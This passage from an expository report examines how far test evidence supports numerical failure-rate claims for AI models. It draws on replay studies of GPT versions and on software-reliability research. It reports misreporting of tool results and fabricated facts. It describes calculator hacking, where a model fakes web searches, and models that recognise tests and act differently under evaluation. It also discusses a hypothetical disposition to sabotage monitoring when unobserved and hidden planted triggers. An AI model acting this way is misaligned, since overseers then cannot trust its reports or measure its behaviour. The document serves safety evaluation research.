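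But a developer learns only after release which rates have changed that much. Before release, it can only look for categories where the forecast differs greatly from the old rate. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's production rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the actual rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. The team's own test of direction did better, probably in part because it compared the simulated rates of both models, so errors common to the two simulations canceled out.

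The team also compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the simplest possible assumption, that every rate stays as it was with GPT-5.2. It fixed the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before any member had looked at the production results. These are six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
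| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was closer than the no-change assumption (last month's rate) in 11 of the 20 categories, but on average it was no better. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time. The simulation was better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less.

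The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. At ten million replies a day, that would be 3,520 cases instead of the predicted 170. The average score gives common behaviors more weight, so this category alone accounts for almost nine tenths of the gap by which the simulation did worse than the no-change assumption.

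### Errors from the replay and errors from changed inputs

A forecast can fail because users sent the new model different messages (a failure of stationarity) or because the replay did not reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and messages were the same as in production, so any difference came from the replay conditions. They measured the effect of changed inputs by comparing this result with GPT-5.4's replies to messages from the GPT-5.2 period.

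The replay conditions caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the production system's, which it has since corrected.

This result is fairly encouraging for applying a measured rate to new traffic. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December 2025 and January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. Between those periods, the combined changes in what users sent and in the earlier replies in each conversation altered no measured rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. The result is little evidence about larger changes, such as a new product that attracts different users, and the team warns against extending it to them.

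Agent sessions are harder to replay because the files and websites the agents used have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. The team therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. A judge model then tried to pick the real session from a pair. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

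Rates also varied within a single deployment. For the median category, they varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. The reverse was true for the categories with the largest variation. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so the weekly variation can't be attributed to users alone.

Sampling noise probably also contributed. The GPT-5 sample contains about 200,000 conversations from nearly 14 weeks. If they are spread evenly, a behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear only once or twice a week, and a change from one case to two would look as if the rate had doubled. The team still suggests using the most recent conversations for future forecasts, which makes sense whether the inputs or the system prompts caused the variation.

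### Older public conversations and rare events

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's traffic, so the team repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. For forms of dishonesty that the grader detects by reading the model's private reasoning, the average error was a factor of 2.5 with access to that reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that chance could explain.

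So conversations that are about two years old, from users who may not be typical, still give the right order of magnitude for the rates of many common kinds of misbehavior. An outside auditor could use them to check whether a company's published rate is plausible, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether a new model is slightly better or worse than the old one.

None of this applies to very rare failures. Williams and colleagues state that a million replayed conversations would probably not include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. OpenAI's earlier summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

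A search for new kinds of misbehavior can also miss rare ones. An automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found calculator hacking before release, when nobody yet knew of it. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind. The team calculates that this rules out new kinds that occur more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies, if the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times. At ten million replies a day, an unknown behavior below that rate could still occur more than 250 times a day.

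### Models that recognize tests

A pressure sensor can't detect that it is being tested, so it responds to pressure on a test bench as it would in a chemical plant. A language model may recognize from its input that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. The rate could also be too high, for instance if the model takes more risks because it assumes that nobody will be harmed.

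Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from evaluations. If you picked one test and one real conversation at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

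Williams and colleagues used a similar check on GPT-5.2 and found a much larger difference. A separate copy of the model read complete transcripts and judged whether each came from a test. It correctly labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests, and wrongly labeled 5.38% of production conversations as tests. The tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the mislabeled production conversations seemed to come from users trying out the model or doing homework.

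A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the team also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote during its tasks. In tests of scheming and cheating, 1.2% to 26.8% of cases included explicit reasoning that someone might be testing the model's alignment, compared with 0.018% in production. Reasoning about oversight in general, such as what a grader might want to see, appeared in 62% to 76% of these test cases and 0.12% of production conversations. These counts exclude any awareness that the model doesn't write down, and the team warns that future models may reason less legibly or learn to conceal their intentions.

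The effect on a failure rate could be large. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of test prompts and never misbehaves on those, but misbehaves on one in 10,000 requests that it takes to be from a real user. A developer who runs 300,000 tests then gets useful evidence from only 3,000 of them and has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If none appear, the developer would use the 3/n rule to claim a failure probability below 10^-5, although the true value in use is nearly ten times as high. If the model recognized every test, no number of tests would reveal the misbehavior.

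These numbers come from an extreme case. Frequently recognizing tests doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in them. However, automated monitors judged that GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested had influenced its decisions more often in tests of scheming and cheating than in replayed conversations. A developer can measure the effect on common misbehavior by comparing its rate in tests with its rate in real use on similar requests. This comparison isn't possible for misbehavior so rare that it never appears in logs.

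Replaying real conversations reduces the problem because the input contains few signs of a test. In replayed conversations, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their production values. But to test how a model handles a situation that no user has yet created, a developer still has to invent it, and the model may notice that it is invented.

### Evidence after an update

Under strict practice, as at Sizewell B, testers discard earlier test results after any change to the software and restart the count from zero. The rule is sound because even a small correction can introduce a new fault.

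For AI services, the rule limits how low a failure rate anyone can show. The study's GPT-5.1 conversations cover 28 days, and those from GPT-5.2 begin two days later. At ten million requests a day, 28 days provide 280 million requests. Even if none failed, they would support a bound of only about 10^-8 per request before the count restarted. If the system prompt changes every week, the best possible bound is about 4 × 10^-8.

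The system prompt matters because the failure probability is a property of the whole service. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, proposes tying each claim to a stated version of the service, which includes the weights, system prompt, sampling settings, filters, document retrieval and request routing. Each claim would also include a review date and a list of changes that require earlier reassessment. The grader needs its own version number, because a stricter grader raises the measured failure rate even if the service is the same. To limit the amount of testing, Zhao suggests light monitoring between full rounds, with a full round after important changes. He presents this as a research agenda and hasn't tested it as a whole.

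Discarding all earlier evidence also seems wasteful if an update only fixes a known fault. Some regulators accept arguments based on a predecessor. American rules offer simplified approval for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a change to be at least as safe as what it replaces. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much such an argument can support.

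Suppose the old system fails on demand with a known probability p_A, and an assessor has confidence c that the new system is no worse. If the assessor is right, the new system's failure probability is at most p_A. If not, it could be as high as 1, since nothing else is known about the new system. The worst-case expected failure probability is therefore

c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − c(1 − p_A).

With p_A = 0.001 and c = 90%, this comes to about 0.10, so before any tests of the new system, a 10% doubt about the improvement makes the old system's excellent record almost useless.

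A few tests without failure can greatly reduce the new system's worst-case failure probability. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is below 0.001, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. The worst-case value for the new system starts at 0.11, then falls to 0.005 after ten tests without failure and to 0.00104 after 1,000. Without any history, the rule 1/(t + 2) would give 0.083 after ten tests, so the old system's record is useful here.

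However, no number of further tests can bring the value below 0.001. The assessor has said only that the old system is probably better than 0.001 and that the new one is probably no worse, and both statements allow for a new system at exactly 0.001. The limit disappears if the assessor can argue that the old system may have been free of faults. This argument is plausible for a simple shutdown program, but not for a language model that samples its outputs, because every output has a nonzero probability.

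Assessors can also describe their belief about the old system as a full probability distribution. Littlewood and colleagues prove that using this distribution as the starting point for the new system is too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly better. In an invented example, an assessor gives the old system a 90% chance of failing once in 100,000 demands and a 10% chance of failing once in ten. If the assessor starts with the same belief about the new system, 100 tests without failure practically rule out the higher failure rate, and the expected failure probability falls to 10^-5.

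Now suppose the update would have improved the bad case to one failure in 100 demands. The new system is then certainly no worse than the old one, but the improvement makes any remaining fault harder to find, because a fault that appears once in 100 demands has a 37% chance of staying hidden through 100 tests. The expected failure probability after the same tests is 4 × 10^-4, about 40 times higher.

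Keeping evidence from the old system saves little testing unless the assessor is nearly certain that the new system is an improvement. In one comparison, an assessor with 90% confidence in the improvement needed 100,000 tests to reach an expected failure probability of 1.14 × 10^-4. An ordinary calculation that ignores the old system supports the same figure at 99% confidence after about 40,000 tests. With complete confidence in the improvement, 100,000 tests supported a figure of 2.6 × 10^-5, for which the ordinary calculation would need 175,000 tests. The two calculations measure slightly different things, so the comparison is approximate.

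Littlewood and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from experience with similar changes. Programmers usually succeed when they fix a bug, so c should be above 50%, and adding a safety check to an otherwise unchanged system justifies a much higher value. The record for new language models is less encouraging. A developer who assumed for each behavior that GPT-5.4 was no worse than GPT-5.2 would have been wrong in 13 of the 20 categories, going by the measured rates, though in two of those the rate was only about 1% higher. The argument better suits a new filter placed after an unchanged model, because the filter can only remove outputs, although a user who is refused may try again with different wording.

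The same mathematics applies when the environment changes but the system does not. The assessor then needs confidence that the new environment is no more demanding than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues cite Ariane 5 as a case where that belief was wrong.

### The case for stability over short periods

Engineers handle ageing hardware by assuming a pessimistic constant failure rate for a limited period, and AI providers could do the same for common misbehavior. Nine of the 20 rates in the OpenAI study changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Many rates should change less than that over a few weeks if the model stays the same and nobody edits the system prompt or adds a tool.

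A safety margin would cover most of the remaining change. If OpenAI had claimed that no GPT-5.4 rate would exceed three times the GPT-5.2 rate, it would have been right for 17 of the 20 categories, and a sixfold margin would have covered all of them. But a sixfold margin would have failed for GPT-5.1, which produced extremist content about 18 times as often as GPT-5, though both rates were at most 2 per 100,000. Calculator hacking also first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a margin can't cover a behavior that has no earlier rate to multiply. A margin is therefore easier to defend while the model stays the same than when it is updated.

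Providers can also check whether the rate of a common misbehavior is stable. At ten million requests a day, a misbehavior with a probability of 10^-5 per request occurs about 100 times a day. If the provider grades every reply reliably, a doubling to 200 will be obvious the next day. At 10^-8, the misbehavior occurs about once every ten days, so the provider would need several months to tell a doubling from chance and would probably have replaced the model by then.

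## Numerical claims that test evidence can support

In 1993, two pairs of researchers each found that the failure rates required of aircraft were several powers of ten lower than testing could demonstrate for software before it went into service. Their arguments also limit what an AI developer can claim, although the economics are different for a program that runs in a million copies.

### The test time for very low failure rates

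Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a 10^-9 probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so observing one failure would take, on average, 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Such computers are so expensive that a test rarely includes more than ten.

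Copies of a language model are much cheaper. A million instances accumulate 10^10 hours in 14 months. But those hours accumulate after release, too late to inform the decision to release the model, and few versions of a model stay unchanged for 14 months.

Developers usually repair bugs as they test, and each repair restarts the count of failure-free hours. A reliability growth model is meant to avoid this loss by fitting a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolating it past the last repair. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted line, each further repair divides the probability by about four. At ten inputs a second, the flight computer may fail on no more than 2.8 × 10^-15 of them, which takes 23 repairs. The 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to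 appear. Across the six programs in the data set, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if the trend continued perfectly.

The paper describes one exception. If a system receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 months of testing is enough. This exception doesn't apply to flight control, but it might apply to a model that makes one important decision a day, if someone can check the test answers as quickly as the tests run.

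### Why other evidence adds little

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same weakness of growth models in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testing finds the frequent bugs first, and the remaining ones are harder to find and improve reliability less when repaired. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

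They then considered a program that has run for t hours without failure. If the tester knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without a failure.

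A tester who already has good reason to trust a program needs to do less testing, and the developer's record might provide such a reason. If all n earlier projects reached the required reliability, and nothing else is known, the expected probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, it is 92%. If an AI developer's last five models lacked some dangerous behavior, the formula gives a probability of 6/7, or 86%, that the sixth will lack it too. That estimate is generous, because the formula treats the projects as independent trials with the same chance of success, and the sixth model may be larger and trained in a new way. The developer also has to know that the first five really lacked the behavior.

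Mathematical proofs can contain errors, and the formal description of the program and its surroundings that they rely on may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini expected little from combining kinds of evidence. A good record gives only moderate confidence in the new program, and a feasible number of tests raises that confidence only moderately. Even if engineers built a program with the required reliability, they would not know it until the program had been used a great deal. One way to avoid this problem is to design the plant or vehicle so that no software has to be that reliable.

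In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier work and concluded that its basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the main doubts had shifted to whether the simulation was accurate and whether the testers noticed every failure. AI developers face the same doubts, since they can replay millions of conversations but must trust an automated grader to judge them.

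The review also corrects a common misreading by other authors, that the 1993 paper set a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand. Littlewood and Strigini gave no such limit, and thought it absurd to apply one figure to both a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code and an air traffic control network. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. If they wrote the paper again, they would emphasize uncertainty about the claim itself more. They also saw advantages in evidence that a program has no faults.

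### A conservative calculation from prior belief

Bayesian statistics represents someone's beliefs before a test as probabilities, called the prior, and updates them using the result. The prior is hard to specify because experts can rarely give a probability for every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a single statement from the expert and assumes the worst about everything else.

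1. Before any tests, an expert is 99% sure that a system's probability of failure on demand is below 0.0005.
2. The worst case consistent with this statement puts the 99% at exactly 0.0005 and the other 1% on a system that always fails. The expected failure probability is 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495.
3. The system then passes 50 randomly chosen demands, which rules out a system that always fails. The worst value for the remaining 1% is now a failure probability of about 0.02. A much higher one would probably have shown up in the tests, and a lower one would do less harm.
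4. A system that fails on 2% of demands has a 36% chance of passing 50 tests, compared with 97.5% for the good system. Multiplying each chance by its prior gives 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.0036 and 0.99 × 0.975 = 0.966. The bad system's share of the total is 0.37%.
5. The expected failure probability is therefore 0.9963 × 0.0005 + 0.0037 × 0.02, or about 0.00057.

Fifty tests have reduced the worst-case figure by a factor of 18. On their own, they would support only a bound of 0.06 by the 3/n rule. Most of the support for the lower figure comes from the expert's 99% confidence, so a regulator should examine the reasons for that confidence more closely than the tests. Further tests also can't bring the worst-case figure below 0.0005, because the expert has not ruled out a system at exactly that value.

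### The chance that a program has no fault

Bishop and colleagues remove this lower limit by letting the expert assign some probability to the system having no faults. In *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2016), Xingyu Zhao calls software perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment, and considers perfection possible for sufficiently simple programs.

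*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* gives two uses for the probability that a program is perfect. The first is to assess whether a system will run for its whole lifetime without failing. A program that fails once in a million demands has almost no chance of handling ten million correctly, while a program with a 90% chance of being perfect has at least a 90% chance of handling any number correctly. The second use is for systems with a backup.

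A chance of perfection also makes failure-free tests more convincing. Suppose that a program has a 50% chance of being perfect, and otherwise fails with an unknown probability p. After n tests without failure, the expected failure probability is

p(1 − p)^n / [1 + (1 − p)^n].

Tests would probably have revealed a large p, and a tiny p adds little to the expected failure probability. After n failure-free tests, for large n, that expected probability is at most about 0.28/n whatever p is, so 10,000 such tests bring it down to 2.8 × 10^-5 or less. If the chance of perfection is only 10%, the limit is about 1.1/n.

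However, the tests can't show that the program is perfect, because a program that fails once in a billion demands would almost certainly pass 10,000 tests too. The initial 50% has to come from other evidence, such as a very simple design and a proof that the code meets its specification.

### A complex system with a simple backup

Littlewood applied this idea to nuclear protection systems like Sizewell B's, where a complex computer has a simple backup. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider two channels, either of which can bring the plant to a safe state. Channel A is complex and fails on a demand with probability p_A. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, and it is imperfect with probability p_B.

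The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. As a precaution, the calculation assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability that the system fails is then at most

p_A × p_B.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels is usually wrong because some inputs are hard for both. Multiplying is correct here because p_B is the probability that B contains a fault, not the probability that it fails on a given input. Whether B contains a fault doesn't depend on which input arrives.

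In practice, an assessor has to estimate both probabilities, and the same mistake could affect both, for instance if both teams misunderstood what the plant needs. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common causes:

P ≤ C + P_A × P_B.

Littlewood and Rushby consider C = 10^-5, P_A = 10^-3 and P_B = 10^-2 plausible for a well-built system, which gives a total of 2 × 10^-5. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, uses 10^-3 for P_B instead and gets 1.1 × 10^-5. Making the backup ten times more trustworthy reduces the total by less than half, because C now makes up most of it.

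The same calculation could apply to the earlier example of a model that authorizes payments behind a $1,000 filter. If the model wrongly approves a large payment in one in 10,000 requests, and the filter has a 1% chance of being faulty, the product is 10^-6. C covers mistakes such as overlooking that a customer could lose $5,000 in ten payments of $500.

At a million requests a day, a failure probability of 10^-6 per request would mean one failure a day on average, apart from those covered by C. As with other shared flaws, this average combines a 99% chance that nothing gets through with a 1% chance of up to 100 wrong payments a day.

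The backup also protects against people who search for failures. An attacker may find a message that makes the model approve a large payment every time, which raises p_A to 1, but a perfect filter would still block the payment. However, a single failure in the final tests refutes the claim that the filter is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would then require replacing that channel completely. A filter can also block legitimate payments, which they treat as a separate risk.

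### Whether a model can be free of a disposition

A language model that gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 requests has faults, so it is not perfect. Even a model with no known errors gives every possible output a probability above zero if it samples its outputs. Zhao also develops a weaker notion, quasi-perfection, and uses 10^-7 as the threshold in his numerical examples. A claim about a language model would similarly have to be that its failure probability is too small to matter in the stated use.

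A developer might still claim that a model lacks a particular disposition, meaning a stable tendency to act a certain way in a certain situation. One example is sabotaging the monitoring software whenever the model concludes that nobody is checking. A model that gets dates wrong every day can still lack this tendency. Absence is most plausible for dispositions that require something specific in training, such as a hidden trigger that an attacker planted in the data. It is less plausible for giving harmful advice, because that uses the same knowledge as giving harmless advice, and models that nearly always refuse have given harmful advice when sampled repeatedly.

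The developer would first have to define the claim precisely enough that a single case could refute it. The developer would then have to explain how the disposition could arise in training and show why it did not, for example by searching the training data for planted triggers. Ordinary tests add little evidence, because a model with a rare trigger passes them as easily as a model without the disposition, and a model that sabotages only when unobserved may detect that it is being tested.

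A more useful test checks the search method itself. Developers can deliberately train models to have the disposition and count how many of them an independent audit team identifies. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that the real model has the disposition, and that the audit finds it in 90% of affected models and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the model has the disposition falls to

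(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%.

If the audit finds only half of affected models, the result is 5.3%. To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90% of them, the audit would have to identify all 29 affected models in a test of 29. Repeating the audit on the real model would help less than this formula suggests, since a method that missed the disposition once will probably miss it again.

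The 1.1% figure is probably too low, because it optimistically assumes that deliberately trained dispositions are as hard to find as accidental ones. The 1.1% is also the chance that every copy has the disposition. For now, claims of perfection are easier to defend for simple software around the model than for the model itself.

### Tests that may depend on one another

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. An assessor may believe this without being certain, and Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculate how this doubt affects the assessment. In their model, every test has the same overall failure probability x, but a failure is followed by another with probability λ. The tests are independent if λ = x, while at λ = 1 every test in a series has the same result as the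 first. A system with x = 10^-4 and λ = 1 therefore has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether the series contains ten tests or ten million.

They considered three assessors who were initially 60%, 63% and 83% confident that a system's failure probability was at most 10^-4. Each saw a 5% chance that tests tend to repeat the previous result. As failure-free tests accumulated, the worst-case confidence in that bound at first rose almost as it would with independent tests, then peaked and fell towards zero.

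Suppose, as a simplified example, that an assessor gives an 80% chance to a good system that fails once in 20,000 independent tests, a 15% chance to a bad one that fails once in 5,000 independent tests, and a 5% chance to a bad one whose tests all give the same result. After 10,000 tests without failure, the assessor's confidence in the good system rises to 87%, but after 100,000 it falls to 10%. By then even the good system should have failed about five times, so a perfect record suggests that something is wrong with the tests. If the assessor had been certain that the tests were independent and had given the bad system the full 20%, confidence would have been 95% after 10,000 tests and almost 100% after 100,000.

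The doubt therefore limits how much confidence tests can provide, and more tests of the same kind don't raise the limit. The assessor has to reduce the doubt, for example by drawing prompts from different sources and inserting known failures to check that the grader reports them. Salako and Zhao also mention preliminary results in which allowing some chance that the system is perfect brings the two calculations much closer together. Doubt in the other direction, that a failure makes the next test more likely to succeed, had no noticeable effect.

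### How to write the claim

Suppose a developer samples 3 million real conversations with an assistant that can edit users' files, and detects no case where it deleted a file without being asked. By the 3/n rule, this supports a rate below one in a million conversations at 95% confidence. A complete claim would have these parts.

| Part | Wording in this example |
|---|---|
| Misbehavior | The assistant deletes a file that the user did not ask it to delete |
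| Detection | A program compares every deletion with the user's requests, and the claim assumes that it misses none |
| Input distribution | All consumer traffic in March, sampled at random |
| Exposure | One conversation, from the first message to the last |
| Version | The weights, system prompt, tools, filters and sampling settings in use on 1 March |
| Period | 1 April to 30 June |
| Rate and confidence | Below one in a million, at 95% confidence |
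| Changes that void the claim | Any change to the version, a new kind of input, growth in any class of request beyond a stated margin, a published way to trigger deletions, or one confirmed case |

The 95% describes the method. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true, which would require a prior.

Each broken condition changes the rate that the same 3 million conversations support:

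| What turns out to be wrong | Upper limit per million conversations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| One deletion had occurred and reviewers found it later | 1.6 |
| The detector misses half of all failures | 2 |
| The developer changed the model halfway through, so only the second half counts | 2 |
| The detector misses nine failures in ten | 10 |
| Some kinds of request have become ten times as common | 10 |
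| The conversations came from 30,000 users, and each user's conversations all succeed or fail together | 100 |
| The conversations were simulated, and the model recognized 99% of them as tests and behaved well in those | 100 |
| One conversation in 1,000 is now of a kind that the sampled traffic never included | About 1,000 |
| Users search for requests that cause deletions | No limit from this evidence |

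The effects of some of these problems multiply. If the detector misses half of all failures and some kinds of request have become ten times as common, the limit rises from one per million to 20 per million. If the detector's misses are the only problem, the developer needs 6 million conversations to bring the limit back to one per million.

The detector's success rate is uncertain. If it catches ten of 20 planted deletions, its true success rate could be as low as 30% at 95% confidence, which raises the limit from 2 to 3.3 per million. Since either estimate could be wrong, the combined confidence is only 90%. The calculation also assumes that real deletions are as easy to detect as planted ones. If the detector never detects files that the assistant overwrites with empty ones, the test sets no limit on the rate of that kind of loss.

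*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* argues that engineers can't relax such conditions slightly and lose only a little confidence, because a small change in a program's inputs can completely change its behavior. The table partly supports this, since a change in 0.1% of the traffic can weaken the claim a thousandfold. But a developer who knows the size of a violation can calculate a weaker limit instead of discarding the evidence.

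### Published figures for AI models

OpenAI's limit on new kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, about 2.9 per 100,000 replies, is a claim of roughly this form. The 3/n rule would give 0.43 per 100,000 for an audit the size of OpenAI's. OpenAI's limit is about seven times as high, largely because it assumes the audit detects a behavior only if it appears at least ten times. Giving a specific threshold is a good way to state imperfect detection, because readers who think the audit needs 20 appearances can recalculate the limit.

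The UK AI Security Institute found that its testers could get around every system's safeguards. One successful attack proves that a system can fail, so this claim doesn't require an input distribution or a confidence level, but it also doesn't give a failure rate.

### Whether to state a number at all

In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini describe two groups who reject numerical claims for critical software. Some practitioners, whom they respect, think that nobody can measure the probability of failure from design faults. These practitioners believe that demanding a number wastes resources and invites self-delusion, and they want better development practices instead. Others defend existing certification rules by citing Littlewood and Strigini's own argument that nobody can demonstrate 10^-9, and conclude that regulators are right not to ask for it.

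Littlewood and Strigini reply that the two groups can settle their disagreement only by arguing about which practices lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probabilities. They consider it a benefit of the method if the calculation shows little reason for confidence before a system enters service. In 1993, they had summarized the aviation rules as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody could prove that a system met this requirement.

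A figure of one in a million for AI misbehavior can mislead the developers who report it, because it is easy to quote without its conditions, and several of those conditions can fail without anyone noticing. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing the number of trials and the detector's measured miss rate next to the figure, and by giving no figure for deliberate attacks.

Leaving out the number can also make it harder to decide what other safeguards a system needs. According to Bishop and colleagues, the original requirement for Sizewell B's main protection software was a failure probability of 10^-4 per demand, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. The assessors then reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and relaxed the requirement to 10^-3. Without a stated requirement, they could not have seen how far the evidence fell short or how much the backup system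 had to contribute. Similarly, an AI developer who can support no stronger claim than one unwanted deletion in 100,000 conversations could use that figure to decide whether the assistant needs a confirmation step or a copy of every file it can edit.
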